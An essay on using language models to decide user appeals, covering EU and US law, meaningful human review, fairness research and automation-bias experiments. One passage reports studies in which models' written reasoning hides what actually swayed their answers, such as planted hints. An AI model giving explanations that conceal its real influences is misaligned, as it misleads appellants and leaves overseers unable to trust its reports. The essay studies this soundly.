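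Training can also help. Kondapally and colleagues trained a model to treat paired tweets alike, which reduced dialect bias for some traits, but the improvement didn't consistently hold when the model compared the tweets side by side.

An operator should also monitor the outcomes of real appeals, because invented test appeals may not resemble what people write. The language of an appeal is easy to record, but the writer's race and education usually aren't. Equal grant rates across groups don't prove equal treatment, since the first decisions may have been less accurate for one group. Abdullah and Orji cite research showing that software for detecting toxic language flags African American English more often than equivalent standard English, so a larger share of appeals from speakers of that dialect might deserve to succeed.

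Suppose two groups each file 1,000 appeals. In the first group, 300 are deserving, and the model grants 85% of those and 10% of the rest, for a total of 325. In the second, 500 are deserving, and the model grants 55% of those and 10% of the rest, also a total of 325. The grant rates are the same, but deserving appellants lose 15% of the time in the first group and 45% in the second. To detect this difference, the operator would need people who know each group's language to decide a sample of that group's appeals again, without seeing the model's verdicts.

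## Must a person decide, and does it matter to the people who appeal?

An operator worried about these weaknesses could have a person make the final decision on every appeal. In the European Union, a platform may not let a model decide a user's complaint entirely on its own, but it is less clear how much a person has to do. People tend to rate decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by people, though not in every experiment, and better procedures can narrow the gap.

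### Complaints to platforms in the EU

Article 20 of the DSA requires all but the smallest online platforms to let users complain, free of charge, about decisions such as removals and suspensions. Users have at least six months to complain. The platform must give reasons for the outcome, and it must reverse its decision if, for example, the complaint shows that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and a platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

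A model that refuses complaints without any staff involvement clearly breaks this rule, but it is less clear whether a model breaks it when a team audits a sample of the refusals. According to a 2024 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, the wording seems to let staff supervise at a high level instead of examining every complaint. If so, the audit might be enough.

The stricter reading has at least as much support in the text. The rule sets two conditions, supervision by staff and a decision that isn't solely automated. If general supervision satisfied both, the second condition would add nothing. Under Recital 58, part of the law's explanatory preamble, complaint systems should be "subject to human review where automated means are used", though this could also mean review of the system as a whole. Meta received seven million hate speech appeals in one month. If all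 of them came from the EU, the stricter reading would require seven million human decisions, while the looser one might require a few thousand audits.

Article 21 gives users access to the out-of-court bodies that decided 7,770 disputes in late 2025. A national regulator certifies each body after checking its independence and expertise. Users pay little or nothing. The platform has to cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. Article 21 has nothing like the sentence about automated means, so these bodies could apparently rely on a model more heavily than a platform can.

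Under a separate rule, Article 12, a platform's contact channel for users "shall not solely rely on automated tools" (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*). Jasmine Ault, the Canadian who could reach only chatbots after losing her accounts, would have had grounds for a second complaint if she had lived in the EU.

### Decisions with serious effects

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also covers insurers, lenders and employers. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. A company may automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

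Even when a company relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, the person affected can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The company can therefore automate the first decision but not the whole appeal. Having a second model review the first model's work wouldn't satisfy the rule unless the appellant could also get a person to intervene.

In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU took a broad view of what counts as a decision. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. It argued that it only calculated scores and that the lenders who bought them made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

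The same reasoning could apply to appeals. If a model recommends refusal and the reviewer almost always agrees, the recommendation might count as the decision, even though a person signs the letter. This is an inference, because the judgment concerned two separate companies rather than a model and a reviewer within one company. An operator would still be unwise to assume that a signature takes its system outside Article 22.

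Suspending a social media account doesn't always affect the user significantly enough to fall under Article 22. In 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in favour of Danny Mekić after X's software misclassified one of his posts and X secretly made his account harder to find. The court considered the effect significant, partly because he used the account for his work. The football supporter uses her account to run a supporters' group, which makes her case weaker than if she needed it for her livelihood but stronger than if her use were purely private.

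The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to AK Europa, the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. A later draft, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May, kept the right but clarified that a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

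None of this is law yet, so Article 22 still applies in its original form. The governments agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, but Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that talks can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own.

### The AI Act's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which it lists in an annex. The list includes systems that decide on public benefits, screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but not ordinary content moderation. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It mentions *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when they should question it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,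 training and authority.

Both duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment signed in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the systems in that list (amending text on EUR-Lex). Systems already in use before then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Someone who appeals an automated refusal of benefits may therefore wait years for these duties to help.

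Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask for the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it should apply from the general start date of August 2, 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that duties the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates.

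But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027 and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. An appellant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list. The right is also narrow. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have limited practical impact alongside the similar right in the GDPR, which isn't restricted to high-risk systems.

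### Britain and the United States

Britain has kept the right to appeal to a person while making it easier to automate the first decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22, permits most significant automated decisions as long as the person affected can learn about the decision, respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. It sets stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a purely formal signature doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

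The United States has no general rule that a person must decide appeals, but some sectors and states have their own rules. In Medicare Advantage, the private health plans for older Americans, a physician must decide any appeal against a refusal based on lack of medical necessity. The physician needs suitable expertise and must not have taken part in the first decision. This goes further than most European rules, which don't specify the reviewer's profession or require someone new to the case.

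California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that, from January 1, 2027, require businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. A business generally doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. A business that provides this appeal can therefore generally automate first decisions even for people who would have opted out.

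The table applies these rules to the supporter's suspension.

| Rule | What it offers an appellant | Does it cover her account? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20 | A reasoned decision that isn't solely automated | Yes, in the EU |
| DSA, Article 21 | Independent but non-binding review | Yes, in the EU |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention | Only if the effect on her is significant |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | Human oversight and an explanation | No, moderation isn't on the list |
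| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Human intervention | Only if the effect on her is significant |
| California's rules | An opt-out or a human appeal | No, social media accounts aren't covered |

In the EU, she could complain about the suspension and insist that the platform not let a model alone reject her complaint. If she lost, she could go to an out-of-court body, provided that the platform sent that body the post. In most of the United States, she would depend largely on the platform's terms.

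### Real review or a signature

A company can comply with these rules on paper by having an employee approve whatever the model proposes. Courts and regulators have begun to ask companies for evidence of *meaningful human review*, which is review by a person with the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome.

The best-known case concerns Uber drivers whose accounts the company closed over alleged fraud. Uber said a specialist team of employees had reviewed the software's findings before closing the accounts. A lower court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 and described the human role as little more than symbolic. The appeal court found that Uber hadn't adequately shown what its employees had assessed or what qualified them to do so.

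The two courts disagreed mainly about proof. The appeal court found that Uber's evidence didn't show a real assessment, but it didn't find that nobody had looked at the cases. A platform in the same position would need records of what its reviewers saw, how long they took and how often they departed from the model's recommendation. Without such records, Meta's promise that people make the final decision on account closures would be hard to defend in court.

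European data protection authorities had set a similar standard in guidelines from 2018. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person carrying it out must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines also warn companies not to fabricate human involvement to escape Article 22. In 2025, the Dutch authority consulted on more detailed guidance, which also covers factors such as time pressure and the design of the reviewer's screen. California's rules similarly require the reviewer to know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

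Time is probably the hardest condition for a large platform to meet. *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024) cites estimates that ordinary moderators spend 10 to 30 seconds on a piece of content. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, the supporter's 120-word appeal alone takes 30 seconds to read. A moderator at that pace would have no time left for her post, the rule or the exemption. The estimates are for first reviews, and platforms may allow more time for appeals. If they don't, the person who reads her appeal is unlikely to give it meaningful review, even with full authority to grant it.

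### Is a machine's review less fair to the people it affects?

People seem to distrust machines mostly on questions that call for human judgment. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Lee described four workplace decisions to participants and told them either a manager or an algorithm had made each one. For mechanical tasks, such as scheduling, participants considered the manager and the algorithm equally fair. For tasks that seemed to require human skills, such as hiring, they considered the algorithm less fair, often because they thought it lacked intuition.

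Some appeals look like mechanical tasks and others don't. Checking whether a payment arrived on time is mechanical, but most people wouldn't say the same of judging whether a woman quoted a slur to condemn it. A request for clemency is even less mechanical.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested the closest parallel to an appeal. In two experiments, people read about legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge and rated how fair the procedure was. They rated proceedings before the human judge as fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. In some versions, people rated the AI proceeding as no less fair than a human one.

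Their results also suggest why the gap exists. The belief that a human judge would reach a more accurate result and consider the case more thoroughly mattered more than doubts about whether a machine could listen to people or understand their point of view. If so, a good record of accuracy might improve a model's reputation more than a sympathetic tone would. Participants may also have found it easier to name accuracy than to explain a general unease.

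In content moderation, the preference for humans is weaker. Gonçalves and colleagues (*Common Sense or Censorship*, 2023) surveyed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal about the removal of posts containing profanity or hate speech. The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm had removed the post and what explanation the user received. Participants considered the algorithm more transparent than the human moderator, especially when the user received no explanation. Perhaps they assumed that an algorithm follows fixed rules, while a moderator who gives no reason might be acting on a whim.

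Sending users to the community guidelines for more information made the outcome seem less fair and reduced trust. The supporter's notice, which only named the platform's rules on hateful conduct, was not much more informative than a link to the guidelines.

A chance to be heard may not be enough on its own. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020), participants contested unfavourable moderation decisions through several forms of appeal. None of these forms made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none gave participants a greater sense of control. In their written appeals, many also objected to inconsistent enforcement, to automation and sometimes to moderation itself.

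This seems to conflict with the finding that a hearing makes an AI judge seem fairer, perhaps because the two studies put people in different positions. Chen and colleagues asked people to assess a procedure from the outside, where a hearing is an obvious advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues asked people to respond to a decision against them, and someone who expects to lose takes little comfort from an appeal form.

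The outcome also strongly affects how fair people think a decision is. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. The outcome affected their ratings more than being told that the algorithm was very biased against particular groups. A platform could therefore raise its fairness ratings by granting more appeals, including undeserved ones, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to judge an adjudicator unless they report winners and losers separately.

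There is less evidence about speed. People welcome a fast grant, but a fast refusal can suggest that nobody read the appeal, as Meta's users complained to the Oversight Board. A platform could remove this impression by waiting a day before sending each refusal. The review would then seem more careful and fair, even though only its timing had changed.

The participants in these experiments usually read about invented cases, and someone who has actually lost ten years of photographs may react differently. Most of the experiments also took place before people had much experience with LLMs. More than a billion people now use AI, and familiarity could have made them more comfortable with a model's verdict or more aware of its mistakes.

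### Is legitimacy more important than accuracy?

Huang thinks researchers pay too much attention to how accurately LLMs moderate, because hard cases often have no agreed answer to measure accuracy against. The US Supreme Court decided 43 free speech cases in the two decades before June 2024, and at least one justice dissented in 26 of them. If the country's most senior judges can't agree, a moderation system can't be expected to find the single correct answer either.

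A case can be hard because important context is missing. Calling someone a "Cheesehead" is affectionate among American football fans but may be an insult to a Dutch person. Rules can also be vague or conflict with each other. Facebook once applied its ban on child nudity to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack, then restored the photograph for its historical importance. In other cases, following a rule's wording would defeat its purpose.

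Huang argues that in hard cases a platform should aim for *legitimacy*, meaning that people have good reason to accept its authority even when they lose. This requires a well-reasoned justification and a real chance for users to take part. In easy cases, a platform should aim for accuracy, speed and openness about how the system works. Huang would use LLMs mainly to separate hard cases from easy ones, supply context, draft explanations and talk with users, and would have experts decide the hard cases.

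If reasonable people disagree about whether a joke broke a rule, the appellant can reasonably demand that someone consider her explanation and answer it, though not that she win. Ignoring her main point wrongs her even if the verdict is defensible.

But the argument covers fewer appeals than it may seem to, because many are hard only for the system that made the first decision. A classifier misjudged the supporter's post, but a person who read it with the rule would probably see at once that the exemption applies. A person would probably also see at once that a Reddit bot was wrong to remove the comment because "entrenched" contains a banned string of letters. People appealing decisions like these need a correct answer, and a thoughtful explanation of a wrong one would not make up for it.

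Some of Huang's reasons for keeping LLMs away from routine decisions are also dated. Huang pointed out in 2024 that LLMs were slower and more expensive than older classifiers. Speed and expense matter when a system screens every post, but there are far fewer appeals, and a few seconds make no difference to someone who would otherwise wait days. Huang also judged that LLMs could not match expert moderators in the short run. That was a reasonable view of the models of the time, but it needs retesting on current ones.

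Some evidence supports the idea that acceptance depends on reasons. Huang quotes a finding from Katsaros and colleagues (2024) that users who received some explanation for a removal were less likely to have posts removed later. Explanations may teach people the rules or make them more willing to follow them. Alternatively, moderators may be more likely to explain removals to users who seem receptive.

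### When human review is slow or absent

Defenders of automated appeals can reply that the careful human reviewer in Huang's argument often doesn't exist. An appellant may get a moderator who has 20 seconds for the case, a reply after several weeks, or no reply at all. Huang accepts part of this point, writing that for easy cases online "justice delayed is justice denied" and acknowledging that there are too few experts to give most users a chance to take part.

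An invented example shows the trade-off between delay and accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people deserve to win their appeals. Human reviewers take 21 days and wrongly refuse 5% of them. A model decides at once but wrongly refuses 15%. Under human review, the 1,000 people lose a total of 21,000 days of access while they wait. Under the model, nobody waits, but 100 more people wrongly lose their appeals.

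If each of those 100 people stays locked out for *D* days, the model does more harm than the human reviewers when

100 × *D* > 21,000,

that is, when *D* is more than 210. For a 30-day suspension, the model would cause much less total harm, even though it makes three times as many mistakes about deserving appellants. For a permanent ban, it would cause more. Adding up days also treats one person's year of exclusion as equal to a short delay for many people, which probably understates how bad the permanent ban is.

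The calculation assumes that the operator must choose either the model or a person. If people whose appeals the model rejected could still go to a person, most of the quick grants would remain and fewer wrongful refusals would be final. The GDPR and the British law envisage roughly this arrangement for significant decisions, in which a machine decides first and anyone who objects can go to a person. But it works only if appellants know about the human stage and don't give up because it takes too long.

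Another argument for human review doesn't depend on error rates. An employee who notices that a rule produces an absurd result can raise this with whoever writes the rules or refuse to apply it. The employee can also be held responsible. A model can flag a problem, but it has no standing in the organisation and faces no consequences for its decisions. This argument is strongest for reviewers with real discretion and weak for contractors who must follow a script and meet a quota.

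### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Reasons matter to appellants partly because people can't contest a decision they don't understand. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by Europe's main consumer organisation, BEUC, makes this point about credit, insurance and housing. LLMs are very good at writing fluent reasons, which Huang counts among their main advantages. Huang cites research in which users found the models' explanations convincing, and other work in which models explained contextual cases well after humans had supplied the outcome.

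The second result is also a reason for caution, because a model that can write a good explanation for an outcome it was given can do the same for a wrong outcome. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, the legal expert read opposite answers to the same questions and found no unsound analysis on either side. An appellant who receives a persuasive refusal may therefore give up a case she should have won.

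Experiments show that a model's stated reasoning can leave out what changed its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a few worked examples. In one version, the correct answer to every example was A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Such biases reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 types of task.

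Models trained to reason at length before answering did better but still often failed to mention what had influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into the prompt and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are well behind current ones, which may mention such influences more often.

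In an appeal, the hidden influence could be the supporter's apology. A model might take it as an admission, refuse her appeal and then explain that the post contained a slur, which would be true but wouldn't reveal the mistake. People also leave out what influenced them. Judges in Posner and Saran's comparison were swayed by a defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant, and a judge is unlikely to write that in an opinion.

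The stated reasons can be useful even if they don't reflect how the model reached its decision. The supporter can check whether the cited rule exists, whether the quotation from her post is accurate and whether the explanation deals with the exemption. If the explanation doesn't deal with the exemption, she has a good argument for the next stage. For this purpose, the reasons need to be specific and correct, and a link to the guidelines is useless.

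Reasons are much less useful for finding bias or other improper influences, because a biased model can write the same explanation as a fair one. A counterfactual test, which reruns the appeal with one element changed, is more informative. If, over many runs, the supporter wins without the apology and loses with it, the apology made the difference. Such tests are easier to run on models than on people, who would remember the first version.

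EU law gives operators some reason to provide this kind of information. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, in which a person couldn't get a cheap mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that people in this position have a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. An operator can test this for an LLM by rerunning the case with different data, without relying on the model's own explanation.

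## Do human reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

A right to human intervention helps an appellant only if the reviewer notices when the model is wrong. Lawmakers tend to assume the reviewer will. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector policy. In experiments, people who review a machine's advice correct some of its mistakes, miss many others and reject a fair amount of correct advice.

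### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias takes two forms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users of automated systems in settings such as aviation act on incorrect advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag. Similarly, someone reviewing appeals could sign a wrong refusal recommended by the model, or rely on a model's summary that leaves out the sentence in which the football supporter condemns the slur.

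Reviewers can also make the opposite error and dismiss correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. ForkLog, relaying a Bloomberg report, writes that 12 of 13 content moderators found their work harder after their employers introduced AI. One of them, at a firm in Kazakhstan, said the tool was wrong 80% of the time and that the team no longer looked at its suggestions. Ignoring the tool is sensible if that estimate is right, but the team wouldn't notice if the tool improved.

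Reviewers can accept a model's wrong verdicts or reject its correct ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) concludes from experiments with the US Military Academy and the general public that reducing one error doesn't automatically reduce the other. A warning that the model makes mistakes could lead reviewers to reject more of its correct verdicts.

### Benefits advisers and a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people get public benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules for food assistance. Thirty-one worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

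On the 35 questions that at least some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without a suggestion, 73% with a correct one, and about 20% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which at least three quarters of the unaided caseworkers got right, cutting it by about two thirds.

This is bad for people like the supporter, whose case is easy to decide for anyone who reads the whole post alongside the rule. A reviewer who would have granted her appeal without help might well refuse it after reading a model's recommendation to refuse.

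The caseworkers also gained less from good advice than they could have. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. They were both too trusting and too sceptical because they couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. The caseworkers estimated that they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and the chatbot's quality made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it.

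Answering exam questions differs from reviewing a decision. Also, 37% of the participants failed a demanding attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar weakness when they tested more than 420 people on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini got 31.1% of the questions wrong. Unaided people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of all questions, so people could have corrected at most 29% of its mistakes, even if they had known exactly when to overrule it. On the questions where the model was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.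 The gain came mainly from people adopting the model's answer when it was right. Their accuracy didn't improve significantly where the model was wrong.

Unlike most platform appeals, some of those questions need expert knowledge. The kind of mistake also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, and misapplied rules are mostly what an appeals reviewer has to catch. The experiment used only ten tables, so the exact rates may reflect those tables more than rules in general.

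### Judging before or after seeing the verdict

One possible remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's verdict. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 members of the public in Spain. Each read three criminal cases with witness statements and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the system's assessment, and half judged it afterwards.

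| Share who judged correctly | Before seeing the assessment | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Third case, assessment wrong | 66% | 37% |
| First two cases, assessment right (both judged correctly) | 35% | 63% |

Seeing the model's assessment first made people's judgments worse when the assessment was wrong and better when it was right. A reviewer who judges first therefore avoids being misled by a wrong assessment but also loses the help of a good model.

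Judging first also improved the final decision less than the table suggests. The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% of them then gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the people who saw the assessment at the start, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 people in the two groups accepted the wrong assessment outright, but 67 chose "medium". A reviewer who can only grant or refuse an appeal has no middle option, so it is hard to know what those 67 would have decided.

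Judging first thus mostly improved the first judgment, and participants lost much of that benefit when they revised it. An operator that keeps only the final answer discards the first judgment. However, Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Those people were most accurate when they judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's estimate.

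### Time, effort and labels

Reviewers need time to disagree with a model's advice. Collins's *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* describes an experiment in which people had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each prediction and sometimes saw deliberately wrong advice. Those with 25 seconds were more likely to depart from it. Following advice that is usually right can be reasonable with only ten seconds to decide, so it isn't necessarily a failing in the reviewer. But ordinary moderators reportedly get a similar amount of time, 10 to 30 seconds per item. Operators also can't count on advice to save time, since caseworkers in Gosciak's study took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without.

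Targets for closed cases per hour probably make the problem worse, because the fastest way to meet them is to agree with the model. Paying reviewers for accuracy may not fix this. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for being in the most accurate 10% and found no meaningful effect, though the bonus was only £0.75.

Disagreeing often takes more work than agreeing, because the reviewer has to write a new decision. Beck and colleagues simulated this by requiring some participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants accepted more of the AI's errors but rejected fewer of its correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others). Making disagreement more work is therefore not always a mistake, especially when the model is usually right. An alternative is to make agreement more work too.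 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers document their reasons whether they agree or disagree, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements.

In Beck's experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more correct figures.

The direction of the model's error may also matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. According to PsyPost, the suggested score was always five out of ten, for work that deserved either an eight or a two. When the score was too harsh, the experts' final marks were 22% further from the correct mark if the score was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a person. When the score was too lenient, the label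 made no significant difference. If appeals reviewers behave the same way, they will be particularly reluctant to correct a model's wrongful refusals. However, marking is a different task, and the experts may have seen a harsh AI as rigorous.

Reviewers find a verdict harder to resist when it comes with fluent reasons, because the reasons look like the result of careful work. The Polish examiner who marked GPT-4.1's judgment noticed its faults only on careful reading. Gosciak and colleagues suggest adding word-for-word quotations from the policy so that a motivated reader can check them, but were still studying whether this improves accuracy. Quotations would expose an invented rule but not an omission, such as a draft that refuses the supporter's appeal without mentioning the exemption.

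### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the best-known argument that human oversight gives false comfort. It surveys 41 policies. Some forbid decisions based solely on automation, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require meaningful human input. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

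Green first objects that the evidence suggests human reviewers can't catch an algorithm's mistakes. People defer to algorithms when they shouldn't, and when they override one, they often make the decision worse. Explanations don't reliably help people spot errors and can increase their trust in bad advice. Green's second objection is that an ineffective human check still looks like protection, so it lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm that it would otherwise have to fix or abandon. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

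Green's first claim may be too sweeping. Of the participants whom Agudo and colleagues asked to judge first, two thirds got the third case right before they saw the wrong assessment. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), a test on Korean hate speech, human moderators were right about 75% of the posts on which three GPT-4o moderators disagreed, while GPT-4o alone was right about 43%. The military study found that its trained group was less prone to automation bias than the public, though the academy may attract people who are already more careful. How well people oversee a machine depends on who they are and how the task is set up. Green's demand for evidence still holds, since an operator has to show that oversight works with its own reviewers and its own setup.

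Another reply is that the experiments are artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most studies of oversight either use contrived checking tasks or are purely conceptual. A professional who handles appeals every day might do better than a paid volunteer, or might do worse after hundreds of cases. Figures from real offices are hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time, even though just 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement suggests rubber-stamping, but if most of the ratings were low and correct, the officials were usually right to agree. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then returned to their old habits, according to a 2018 study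 by Stevenson cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

Green's second objection is strongest against the defense that human review exists to provide accountability, whatever its effect on accuracy. In 2025, Green described the people who oversee decisions such as Gmail account bans as having "many cases to review" and a tight schedule. It makes little sense to hold these reviewers responsible for mistakes that their working conditions made likely.

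Green wrote about governments, and nobody votes on how a private platform handles appeals. The platform could still test its reviewers as Green asks agencies to, by adding known mistakes to their queues and counting how many they catch.

### Orthos, a machine that drafts both sides

A reviewer who receives one finished draft has to argue against it to disagree. Gradoni proposes giving the reviewer two drafts in *Rhetorical Machines for Human Rights-Based Adjudication*. Orthos, a hypothetical system for the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies, would write one ruling in favor of the user and one in favor of the platform, both based on human rights law and matched in tone and structure. The reviewer would choose one, edit it if necessary and issue it.

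In Gradoni's view, disputes over free expression usually require balancing competing interests, and no calculation produces the right balance. Language models are nonetheless very good at writing in the style of such balancing. Gradoni therefore concludes that the model should supply the reasons and a person should make the decision.

In September 2025, Gradoni tried this by having ChatGPT play Orthos. In the invented case, a 22-year-old art student posts a video of herself lying motionless among rose petals, as part of a project on digital mourning. TikTok removes it as self-harm content and suspends her for seven days. Under human rights law, such a restriction must be suitable for its aim, necessary, and proportionate to the harm it prevents. The platform wins only if the restriction passes all three tests, so failing any one is enough for the user to win. ChatGPT correctly wrote the ruling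 in the user's favor, with reasoning of the form "even if the removal were suitable, it would still be unnecessary". It then used the same structure in the ruling for the platform, as if passing one test were enough.

Gradoni caught the error and thinks it confirms that people must oversee the system. But Gradoni is a legal scholar who spent about twelve hours on the exercise. A reviewer with only a few minutes to read two polished rulings could easily have missed it.

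The design solves two of the problems above. With two drafts there is no default verdict to defer to, and choosing either one takes a single click. It seems best suited to evenly balanced cases. In a one-sided case, making the drafts equally good hides how much stronger one side is, which is what the reviewer most needs to see. For example, the argument for refusing the supporter's appeal is weak, but Orthos would have to make it look as good as the argument for granting it. Good writing might then persuade the reviewer instead of the model. The reviewer may also never learn of a fact that neither draft mentions.

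Gradoni openly acknowledges the role of persuasion and argues that a model's hidden workings matter no more than a court's secret deliberations. The article quotes Albie Sachs, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, who wrote that "every judgment I write is a lie" because the calm text conceals the agitation behind it. But someone who picks between two finished texts can skip the agitation that Sachs went through before signing.

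Orthos would also learn from the reviewers' choices and could record its own choice of ruling without showing it to them. Gradoni suggests that if the two came to agree reliably, the operator might adjust how closely people supervise the system. Hiding the system's choice matters because reviewers who saw it might follow it. Even with the choice hidden, some of the agreement would come from training the system on the reviewers' choices, including their mistakes.

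According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), Rodriguez, a US federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in areas of law he knows well, but only after he has decided the case. The draft therefore can't sway his decision, but he might miss a mistake in it that he would have noticed while writing the reasons himself.

### What a reviewer adds to 10,000 appeals

In the invented example from earlier, a model decides 10,000 appeals and makes 1,150 mistakes. Suppose a person now reviews every verdict, corrects 40% of the mistakes and wrongly changes 3% of the 8,850 correct verdicts. If the model makes *E* mistakes in *N* cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of them and spoils a share *w* of the correct verdicts, the number of mistakes left is

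(1 − *c*) × *E* + *w* × (*N* − *E*).

Here that is 690 + 266, or about 956. Overall accuracy rises from 88.5% to 90.4%.

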